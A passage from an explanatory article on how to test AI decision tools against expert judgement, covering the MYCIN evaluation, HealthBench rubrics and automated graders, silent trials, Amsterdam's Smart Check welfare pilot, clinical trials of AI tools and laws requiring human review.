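| 2 | 31 | 24 |
| 1 | 125 | 3 |
| 0 | 772 | 0 |

The numbers are rounded. Evaluators can observe the second column but not the third. A computer searches for the prevalence and accuracy levels that best fit the observed votes, then uses them to estimate the third column. A person with two votes out of three has about a 79% chance of having the condition, while a person with one vote has about a 2% chance.

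Without further assumptions, two experts are not enough to estimate the prevalence and each expert's sensitivity and specificity, because their answers supply only three independent counts for five unknowns. Three experts supply seven counts for seven unknowns. The basic method also assumes that experts' mistakes are independent, so it will treat a widely shared error as correct. Bertens and colleagues add that its results are hard for clinicians to interpret because it gives each patient a probability instead of a diagnosis.

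### MYCIN's blinded evaluation

When several answers are acceptable, experts can rate decisions instead of supplying one right answer. The classic example is an evaluation of MYCIN, an early Stanford program that recommended antibiotics. An earlier test had been hard to interpret, partly because the specialists disagreed on the best treatments and partly because the study was not blinded. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a second test designed to deal with these problems.

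A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The task was to choose drugs before anyone had identified the organism responsible. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a trainee specialist, a junior doctor and a medical student each worked from the same written summaries. Including the treatment the hospital had actually given, there were ten prescriptions per case.

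Eight specialists from other institutions first wrote their own recommendation for each case. They then rated the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The prescriptions were in random order and in a standard format, and the specialists did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where most raters accepted the prescription | Cases where it missed a treatable organism |
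|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, which is too small to be meaningful with only ten cases. But the test is decent evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists. Without the human prescribers for comparison, MYCIN's 65% would have looked like a poor score. The raters disagreed a lot. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

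The last column tests the prescribers against an outcome, the organism that doctors eventually identified, and their ranking changes. The lowest-rated specialist never missed a treatable organism, while the highest-rated one did. Neither standard is obviously right. The hospital's doctors also missed no treatable organisms, but in six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. A standard that counts only missed organisms rewards such overprescribing.

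The design still works well for any decision without a single right answer, such as whether to approve a spinal injection. A language model is harder to disguise because the length and style of its answers may give it away, so evaluators would need to put all the answers into the same format. The study didn't test whether doctors would have used MYCIN's advice well.

### Rubrics written by physicians

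Experts need a lot of time to rate whole answers, and they have to do it again for each new model. Instead, they can write down their standard once as a rubric, which is a list of criteria that an answer should meet. Other people or software can then apply it repeatedly.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a large example. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The score for a conversation is the total points for the criteria the response meets, divided by the maximum possible points.

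Suppose a user describes chest pain. Under the rubric, a response earns 10 points for advising them to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and loses 6 for naming a definite diagnosis without enough evidence. A response that recommends an ambulance and names such a diagnosis, but doesn't ask about other symptoms, scores (10 − 6) / 15, or 27%.

Physicians also judged whether responses met some of the criteria, to test how consistently people could apply them. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases examined. Removing the votes of seven unusually harsh or lenient physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so these outliers explain little of the disagreement.

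Missing information mattered more. In a smaller set of cases, physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and 13.2% of the time when there was no such uncertainty. When the only uncertainty was medical, they disagreed 13.4% of the time. This supports giving experts the full case, although these types of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

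Whether one AI output ranks above another also sometimes depends on who wrote the rubric. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), different clinicians wrote rubrics for the same case, and the researchers used them to rank the same ten AI outputs. The median correlation (Kendall's tau) between the rankings from two clinicians' rubrics was between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on the experiment. A tau of 0.5 means that two rankings put about three in four pairs of outputs in the same order.

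A rubric written for one country can also be wrong in another. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines. A language model drafted the changes, and a specialist selected and revised them. Two other physicians then reviewed each item without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. The researchers settled the remaining disputes and published revision logs showing what changed and why.

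The adapted version ranked 18 models in largely the same order as a plain translation did. But it changed the verdict on 17.7% of the modified criteria, while regrading the same responses changed 7.3%. The two reviewers both approved 93.6% of the criteria, but agreed only 75.6% of the time on whether a response met them (κ = 0.51).

Even a well-written rubric covers only what its writers anticipated. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single medical errors into otherwise unchanged answers and used rubrics to score both versions. The two scores were often the same. In one example, the score barely changed when the altered answer recommended a dose a hundred times too high. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors and judged in 80.3% of reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Adding criteria for types of error that were already known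 improved detection.

### HealthBench Professional

In 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which covers clinical consultations, documentation and medical research. About a third of its examples come from doctors looking for the models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and 59.0 when run in the company's product for clinicians.

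A short, sensible answer can lose points for omitting items on the list, some of which a doctor may reasonably think unnecessary, so a score of 43.7 does not mean that more than half of the doctors' answers were wrong. Blinded specialists rating whole answers, as in the MYCIN study, might have judged the doctors more favourably. OpenAI also built the test on which its own product came first, although outsiders can use the published data to check the result.

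*InclusionMed* (2026) reports from independent tests of newer models that the original HealthBench no longer separates them well, while HealthBench Professional still shows large differences between tasks. Among ten leading models, the median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients but 48.8 for safety and ethics. A hospital choosing a model to check drug safety would learn little from overall scores.

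### Software that grades software

Physicians could not grade every response from every new model, so a language model usually applies HealthBench's criteria. This grading model needs to be checked, as well as the model being tested.

Evaluators often report macro-F1, which measures how well a grader identifies both met and unmet criteria and gives the two equal weight. This prevents a grader from scoring well by always choosing the more common answer. In the HealthBench data, a grader that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of physicians' verdicts, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the topic.

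More specific criteria may make grading easier. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader scored 0.930 when measured against the majority judgement of three physicians, while individual physicians averaged 0.904 when measured against their colleagues. The researchers caution that this doesn't show the software grades better than physicians, since some criteria were ambiguous even to the physicians who settled the answers.

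Rubrics also seem to work better than asking a model for an overall verdict. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a rubric-based grader's scores correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a model's overall verdict. Even with a correlation of 0.54, the grader and the physicians could often disagree about a particular answer.

A grader that works on one task can fail on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with physicians on five tasks. On one set of diagnostic cases, physicians agreed with each other 67% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them 68% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 did so only 28% and 30% of the time. On emergency cases, however, Claude agreed with physicians 91% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

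A few expert-scored examples can improve an automated grader. Training a smaller model on 93 physician-scored responses from just two of the diagnostic cases raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. But a grader trained this way learns one panel's scoring habits, including any leniency. An institution whose own experts have different standards would need to train, or at least test, the grader on their scores.

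Agreement among several graders is not a substitute for checking them against human judgement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using human labels made model graders agree more with each other but not with people. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a grader against physicians on each criterion separately, because a grader that is good at spotting missing facts may still be bad at judging whether a treatment is safe.

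### Loosening the scoring rule

Evaluators also have to decide how close two answers must be to count as the same, which can change the result more than the choice of model. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 roughly the first 40 words of difficult published cases. The model got 42% right if the correct diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten, but 14% if it had to be in the top three and 12% if it had to come first.

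*Modeling Expert–AI Diagnostic Alignment via Immutable Inference Snapshots* (Panagoulias, Tsichrintzi and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI's reports on 21 skin cases with physicians' final versions. Each report had a main diagnosis and some alternatives. The main diagnoses matched in 15 cases (71.4%). Allowing for similar wording, such as "psoriasis" and "plaque psoriasis", added no matches. Counting any overlap between the two reports' full lists of diagnoses raised agreement to all 21 cases.

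That rule is far too loose to show that the AI was right. If two people each picked three diagnoses at random from the same eight, they would share at least one 82% of the time, but would put the same one first only 12.5% of the time. Under that rule, an AI that ranked a harmless mole first and melanoma third would count as agreeing with a doctor who ranked melanoma first and a harmless mole third.

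The physicians were not independent of the AI either. One physician per case edited the AI's own report, so a diagnosis stayed on the list unless the physician removed it. For the two reports to have nothing in common, the physician would have had to reject every diagnosis the AI had suggested. The reported 95% confidence interval of 83.9% to 100% reflects only the small number of cases, not the loose rule or the physicians' exposure to the AI's answers.

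This study saved the AI's original report before anyone edited it, which is good practice because it shows what the physician changed. A fairer test would fix the scoring rule in advance and have two dermatologists diagnose each case without seeing the AI's report. If their diagnoses also overlapped in all 21 cases, 100% agreement with the AI would be unremarkable.

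## How should the protocol and its reviewers be tested together?

In the study of 21 skin cases, the physicians who corrected the AI's reports also supplied the answers used to judge them, so the study can't separate the quality of the reports from the quality of the corrections. To separate them, an institution needs to measure, on comparable cases, how well people decide alone, how well the protocol decides alone, and how well people decide with the protocol.

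Without people's unaided results, the institution can't apply the no-harm test, and without the protocol's own results, it can't apply the added-value test.

One study can rarely supply all three results safely, so an institution should test in stages, starting with the ones that can't hurt anyone.

| Stage | What it newly reveals | What experts examine | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Accuracy on local cases | Past cases, without seeing the outputs | Protocol no better than current decisions, or clearly worse for some group |
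| Silent trial | Accuracy on live data, and the number of flags | A random sample of new cases, flagged and unflagged | Accuracy well below the retrospective result, or more flags than staff could handle |
| Reader study | Whether experts decide better with the protocol | The same cases with and without it | Experts do worse with it |
| Planted errors | The share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch | Ordinary-looking work that includes known errors | More serious errors would get through than the institution accepts |
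| Small live pilot | How staff use it under real pressure | Every output, with a second expert rechecking a sample | Serious harm, or staff approving outputs unread |
| Randomised trial | Whether the people affected end up better off | Outcomes, without knowing who had the protocol | Likely harm, or a benefit too small to justify the cost |
| Monitoring | Whether the results last | Random samples of current cases | Performance below the level set before launch |

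The last column only works if the institution fills in specific numbers before seeing any results. Stopping may just mean going back a stage to fix something.

### Past cases and silent trials

A retrospective test is cheap, but past cases with known answers may differ from the cases the protocol will be used on. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that looks for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The diagnosis has been confirmed or ruled out only for patients who also had a heart ultrasound, usually because a doctor had a reason to order one. The disease is likely to be more common among these patients than among everyone with an ECG, so a positive result will be correct more often in the test than in a screening programme.

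Past records are also more complete than live ones, because they include everything staff eventually entered. If nurses type up their observations at the end of a shift, a model that relies on those observations may do very well on old records but be useless during the shift, when the observations haven't been entered yet.

A silent trial reveals problems of this kind. Joshi and colleagues describe one for the software that looks for obstructed kidneys in infants. The software's performance deteriorated because the new patients had a different mix of ages and of left and right kidneys, and because the images came in a different format. They point out that comparing the two patient populations beforehand could have saved time. That comparison needs no experts and hardly any money, so it should come before the silent trial.

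In a silent trial, staff decide as usual while the software records its answers, so the trial supplies two of the three results, people alone and protocol alone, on the same live cases. It also collects real mistakes made by the protocol, which are useful later for testing reviewers. *The silent trial*, the paper on the kidney software, recommends running one only where the clinical team sees enough patients to finish in a reasonable time. If 2% of patients have a condition, a hospital must run the software on about 2,500 patients to test it on 50 true cases.

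Researchers have no agreed way to run these trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that silent evaluation has received less attention than either developing models or formally testing them in clinics. Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, who carried out the review, found huge variation in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A vendor's statement that its product passed a silent trial therefore means little by itself. A hospital should ask how many true cases the trial included, who decided the right answers, and whether anyone checked the patients whom the software cleared.

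### How many cases must experts read?

Suppose experts read 300 outputs and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, 300 clean cases show only that the true rate is below about 1%.

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three: after *n* cases without an error, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. Setting 3/*n* equal to the highest acceptable error rate and solving for *n* gives the number of cases to plan for.

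| Highest acceptable rate of serious errors | Cases needed if experts find none | Cases needed if experts find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |

The institution should choose its row and column in advance. If it plans for 300 cases and extends the sample to 475 only after finding an error, the protocol gets two chances to pass. A protocol with a true error rate of 1% would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

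Even if experts find no errors in an overall sample, the error rate in a small group could still be high. If 5% of patients are over 85, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them, and finding no errors in 15 cases is compatible with an error rate of 18%. To rule out a rate above 1% in each of six groups, experts must read 300 cases from each, or 1,800 in all, and find no errors. At five minutes a case, that takes one expert 150 hours. The institution should sample each group separately, because a random sample of all patients would need about 6,000 cases to include 300 people over 85. Even then, if the true rate were 1% in all six groups, the chance of finding no errors in at least one group would be about one in four.

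The rule also holds only if experts notice every serious error. In the mammogram experiment, the very experienced radiologists were right only about 45% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If experts catch 45% of errors, 300 clean reviews are compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.2%, more than double the rule's figure. This is a good reason to have experts answer before they see the output.

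### Cardiologists who missed what the AI flagged

*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested software for detecting severe narrowing of the aortic valve, through which blood leaves the heart. The software uses measurements staff have already taken from an ultrasound. The study used 200 past ultrasounds. Expert cardiologists had judged 100 of them to show severe narrowing. Of the rest, 50 showed moderate narrowing and 50 showed mild narrowing or none.

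Five other cardiologists, all from one hospital, read all 200, the first 100 unaided and the next 100 with the software's result. After a four-week break, they read all 200 again in a new random order, half with the software. This crossover design compares each reader with themselves on the same cases, so an unusually good reader or an unusually easy batch doesn't distort the comparison.

The software flagged all 100 severe cases. Any severe case that a cardiologist missed while using it was therefore one where the correct answer was on the screen. Five cardiologists reading 100 severe cases gives 500 readings each way:

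- unaided, they missed 103 (sensitivity 79.4%)
- with the software, they missed 81 (sensitivity 83.8%)

That improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.073), as could the rise in AUROC, the main outcome, from 0.865 to 0.883 (p = 0.064). Most of the misses were in patients with low-gradient disease, where the pressure difference across the valve is smaller than doctors expect from a severe narrowing. Sensitivity in that group rose only from 66.4% to 71.7%.

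The cardiologists had some reason for caution, because the software also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases. Playford and colleagues argue that those patients had signs of heart damage and may need attention anyway. But someone who copied the software would have flagged every severe case, along with those 18 moderate ones.

One experienced cardiologist did not benefit. When the researchers excluded that person, the improvement in AUROC became statistically significant (p = 0.005). They describe this analysis as exploratory, and it deserves little weight because a hospital that buys the software will also employ some cardiologists who ignore it. The disappointing main result is more credible because the researchers developed the software themselves and their affiliations include a company, Echo IQ.

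The clearest gain was in speed, with average reading time falling from 6.0 minutes to 4.5. Some of that gain may come from practice, because in the first round every reading with the software came after the unaided ones. Still, a hospital might reasonably want software that saves time and does not seem to reduce accuracy. A hospital that wants fewer missed cases should find out why cardiologists reject correct flags before trying the software on patients.

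### Planting errors

A reader study with a very accurate protocol gives reviewers few mistakes to catch, so an institution can add some. The best ones to add are the protocol's own mistakes from the silent trial because, as real errors, they are realistically hard to spot. The set should include both false alarms and wrongly cleared cases, with enough cases from small groups to show whether reviewers miss more errors in those groups.

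Suppose an institution plants 50 serious errors and its reviewers catch 45. Their catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96%. If the protocol makes a serious error in 1% of cases, the reviewers would miss about 10 errors per 10,000 cases if their true catch rate is 90%, and about 21 if it is 79%. If the institution had set a limit of 15, it could not yet be confident of meeting it.

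If errors are planted at a realistic rate of 1%, testing 50 of them takes 5,000 cases, or 125 days for one reviewer at 40 cases a day. At a rate of 20%, it takes about a week, but reviewers will soon notice that errors are unusually common and read more carefully than usual. Planting errors at a low rate across a whole team over several months is probably better. If the institution does this during live work, it should use invented files or have someone ready to intercept the decision, so that no real person is harmed if the reviewer misses the error. Staff should know that such tests happen but not which cases are tests.

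### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A small live pilot shows what happens when decisions affect real people and staff have other work to do. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early live studies of AI decision support, lists what researchers should describe, including how users interacted with the system, how often they agreed with it, and what errors and harms occurred. It does not set a threshold for continuing, so researchers have to decide which results are good enough.

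Amsterdam had to make that decision about Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. A caseworker checks each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with serious errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

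The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, age or nationality. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model that shows how each fact contributes to the score.

According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch public Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a colleague investigated it, and an employee of another department made the final decision. Staff also had training and written instructions on automation bias.

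The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
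| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against people without Dutch nationality in three rows, and against Dutch people in the row for the share of flags that were wrong. When two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, an imperfect model generally can't be equal on every measure. The city chose to equalise the share of applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

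The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few institutions do. They were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly investigate Dutch nationals and women.

To correct the model, the city changed the weights of past cases and retrained it. Among people whose applications had needed investigating, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but a council of benefit recipients and advocates did not, arguing that such a tool was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

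The live pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, though Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. It covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding applications that should be flagged. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. In November 2023 the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

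Some of this was predictable, because more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on such cases will tend to flag too many applicants. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold too low and could easily have raised it. A silent trial on incoming applications would have shown the excess flags before anyone faced an investigation.

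The reversed bias is harder to explain, and may partly be chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, which is 22% more. A gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time even if men and women were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The earlier success could also have been partly luck, since the city tested the correction on the same applications that had revealed the problem.

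The two accounts also disagree about whether the most important comparison was possible. The joint investigation says that a human reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' description of its methods says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the model did replace that check, the finding that it was no better rests on comparing the pilot with earlier applications. Sending a random half of applications to caseworkers would have avoided this problem.

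Three layers of staff review could not have discovered the bias, because an employee reviewing one file can't see that the model wrongly flags more women than men. The reviews may have spared some people an investigation, but finding the pattern required a count across all the files.

Stopping was reasonable because the pilot had found no benefit to offset the harm. But the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found biased, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists fairer treatment and better accuracy than staff among the model's advantages.

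### Better decisions without measurably healthier patients

A pilot can expose serious problems, but it is usually too small to show whether people are better off. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, tested AI Consult, a language model built into its electronic records to help clinicians during visits. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimated that using the tool throughout Penda would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits and treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year. They stressed that the results depended on fitting it into clinicians' normal work and actively encouraging them to use it. All the surveyed clinicians who had the tool said it improved the quality of care, and 75% called the effect substantial.

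A later randomised trial measured what happened to patients. Between April and July 2025, it enrolled 9,691 people at 16 Penda clinics. Chance determined which of 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the care there, had AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days:

- with AI Consult: 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%)
- without it: 94 of 4,654 patients (2.0%)

After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that AI Consult multiplied the odds of treatment failure by 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw rates were slightly worse with the tool and the adjusted estimate favoured it, but neither is clear evidence of an effect. The trial raised no safety concerns. The tool did improve the quality of clinical decisions, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world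 primary care trial*.

These results are compatible. Many patients in primary care recover within two weeks whatever the doctor does, so a better decision often makes no difference to this outcome. The trial was also small for such a rare event. If AI Consult cut treatment failures by 16%, from 2.0% to about 1.7%, a trial would need roughly 28,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. A clinic network could still sensibly adopt the tool for its effect on decisions, as long as nobody claims it has been shown to make patients healthier.

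### A stethoscope that stayed in the drawer

The TRICORDER trial had plenty of patients, but its stethoscope was not used enough. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) tested a stethoscope whose software screens for heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. The trial randomly assigned 96 British general practices with 701,933 registered patients to receive the stethoscope and 109 with 851,242 patients to continue as usual (Hinze, *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*).

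The main analysis, by intention to treat, compared all patients at the practices that received the stethoscope with all patients at the other practices, whether or not anyone used it. Heart failure diagnoses did not rise significantly. Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* attributes this mainly to doctors using the device inconsistently. Among the 12,725 patients whom doctors did examine with it, heart failure diagnoses were twice as common, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*. Those patients were about 2% of everyone registered at the practices with the device, although most of the others did not need the examination.

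Low use can hide a real effect. Suppose a group of practices would normally diagnose 100 people with heart failure in a year, and ten of them are among the patients its doctors examine with the stethoscope. If the device doubles diagnoses among the patients examined, the total rises to 110, an increase that is hard to distinguish from the normal variation between practices.

But the doubled rate may also mislead. Doctors chose which patients to examine with the device, and presumably chose those they were already worried about. Those patients might have received more diagnoses with an ordinary stethoscope too. Randomisation protects only the intention-to-treat comparison, which is also the one that matters to a health service deciding whether to buy thousands of stethoscopes for doctors who may not use them.

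Disappointing results like these are unusual in published work. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues found that 70 of 86 trials (81%) reported a positive main result. Researchers may favour outcomes that software is likely to improve, such as the number of abnormalities found, and trials that show no effect may be harder to publish.

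### When only the person's decision counts

A trial of a bail algorithm cannot simply let the algorithm decide, and nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues still found a way to make the three-way comparison. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes their work as an analysis of a field experiment in which a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation only in randomly chosen cases.

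The following invented figures show how it works.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 560 | 590 |
| Released, misconduct | 140 | 130 |
| Jailed, behaviour unknown | 300 | 280 |

Random assignment should give both columns about the same number of people, *G*, who would behave well if released. The judge alone wrongly jailed *G* − 560 of them, and the judge with the recommendation wrongly jailed *G* − 590. That is 30 fewer whatever *G* is, so the comparison doesn't require guessing how the jailed defendants would have behaved. The recommendation also prevented ten releases that would have ended in misconduct. If both kinds of mistake count equally, it prevented 40 mistakes per 1,000 defendants.

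The algorithm alone is harder to assess. Suppose it would have jailed 50 of the 700 people whom the unaided judge released, and 20 of those 50 went on to misbehave. Jailing all 50 would have fixed 20 mistakes and created 30. Suppose it would also have released 100 of the people whom the judge jailed. If all 100 would have behaved well, the algorithm would make 90 fewer mistakes than the judge. If none would have, it would make 110 more. The data therefore give only a range. Combining both columns can narrow it, but it stays wide if the judge often jails people whom the algorithm would release.

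This approach is more cautious than the study of 62 bail judges described earlier, which filled the gap by extrapolating from the most lenient judges. However, it may leave the comparison between judge and algorithm inconclusive.

The method assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which seems reasonable if nobody else sees it. It also assumes that seeing a recommendation in one case doesn't change the judge's decisions in later ones. That is more doubtful, because a judge who has seen 200 recommendations may start to make the decisions the algorithm would recommend, even when the recommendation is hidden. Imai and colleagues tested for such an effect in the same experiment and found no evidence of it, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect one.

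### Habits that form over time

Wang and Baiocchi focus on measuring these carry-over effects. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm.

They separate four effects. Suppose doctors are tested after six months. Those who have never had a tool are right in 70% of cases, those who receive it for the first time that day in 80%, those who have had it all along in 74%, and those who had it until that day but must now work without it in 66%.

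- The immediate effect, of getting the tool for the first time, is 80 − 70 = +10 points.
- The habituation effect, of having used it all along instead of just starting, is 74 − 80 = −6 points.
- The global effect, of always having it instead of never, is 74 − 70 = +4 points.
- The skilling effect, of losing it after long use instead of never having had it, is 66 − 70 = −4 points.

A trial that measured only the global effect would report a modest success. The other figures show that most of the early benefit has gone and that these doctors would do worse during a software failure than if the hospital had never bought the tool. They don't show why. Doctors might have started accepting everything the tool suggests, or they might have become so tired of it that they ignore it, and each problem would need a different remedy. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the users to find out.

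Many trials randomise case by case whether a doctor gets help, which can misstate the benefit of routine use if doctors form habits around the tool. Suppose the benefit falls steadily from 10 points to 4 as the share of a doctor's past cases with assistance rises from none to all. With a coin flip for each case, doctors will have had help with about half of their past cases, so the trial would measure a benefit of about 7 points. Once the hospital used the tool for every case, the benefit would fall to 4. The Penda trial avoided this problem by randomising clinicians instead of visits.

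Randomising people is enough to measure the global effect. To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some people always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different, randomly chosen times. In their illustration, 20 people take part over five periods. After the first period, the trial always includes people who have just started and people who have just stopped, so researchers can compare them with those who have always or never had the tool.

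The design needs a fairly large staff, and it gives a less precise estimate of the global effect than a simple trial of the same size, because fewer people stay in the same group throughout. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that the simpler trial may be better when few people are available. Their theory covers only yes-or-no decisions and an algorithm that never changes, which excludes language models that the vendor updates every few months.

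For a hospital that already uses a tool, the staggered stops may be the most practical part to borrow. The hospital could withdraw the tool from randomly chosen doctors for a week and measure how well they work without it. This would be a fairer measure than the before-and-after comparison in the Polish colonoscopy study, provided that a few colleagues have never had the tool.

A protocol will stay in use longer than any trial of it lasts, and there is little research on what happens after the trial ends. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for peer-reviewed studies of how clinical AI performs after development. They included 18 studies, which provided little direct evidence from live use. Most of that evidence came from radiology and high-income countries.

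## When does the law require human review?

Laws on human review mostly regulate things such as whether a person took part, what qualifications they had, and whether they could have checked the software's reasoning. These are easier to write into a rule than whether reviewers improve decisions, although trials can measure that.

To compare the rules, suppose a health insurer's software recommends refusing certain treatment requests, and one clinician signs 500 of these refusals a day. An eight-hour day without breaks leaves about 58 seconds for each. The clinician is allowed to reject any recommendation but almost never does. Spending ten minutes on each request would take more than ten full-time clinicians.

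| Rule | Core requirement | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with significant effects, with exceptions | In effect since 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Safeguards for such decisions, and tighter limits if they use health data | In force since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems that people can oversee, and competent people to do it | Adopted, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
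| California SB 1120 | Only a qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary | In force since January 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director must individually review such refusals | In force since July 2026 |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | To avoid regulation as a medical device, software must let clinicians check its reasoning, among other conditions | Current version January 2026, not binding |

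### Decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest.

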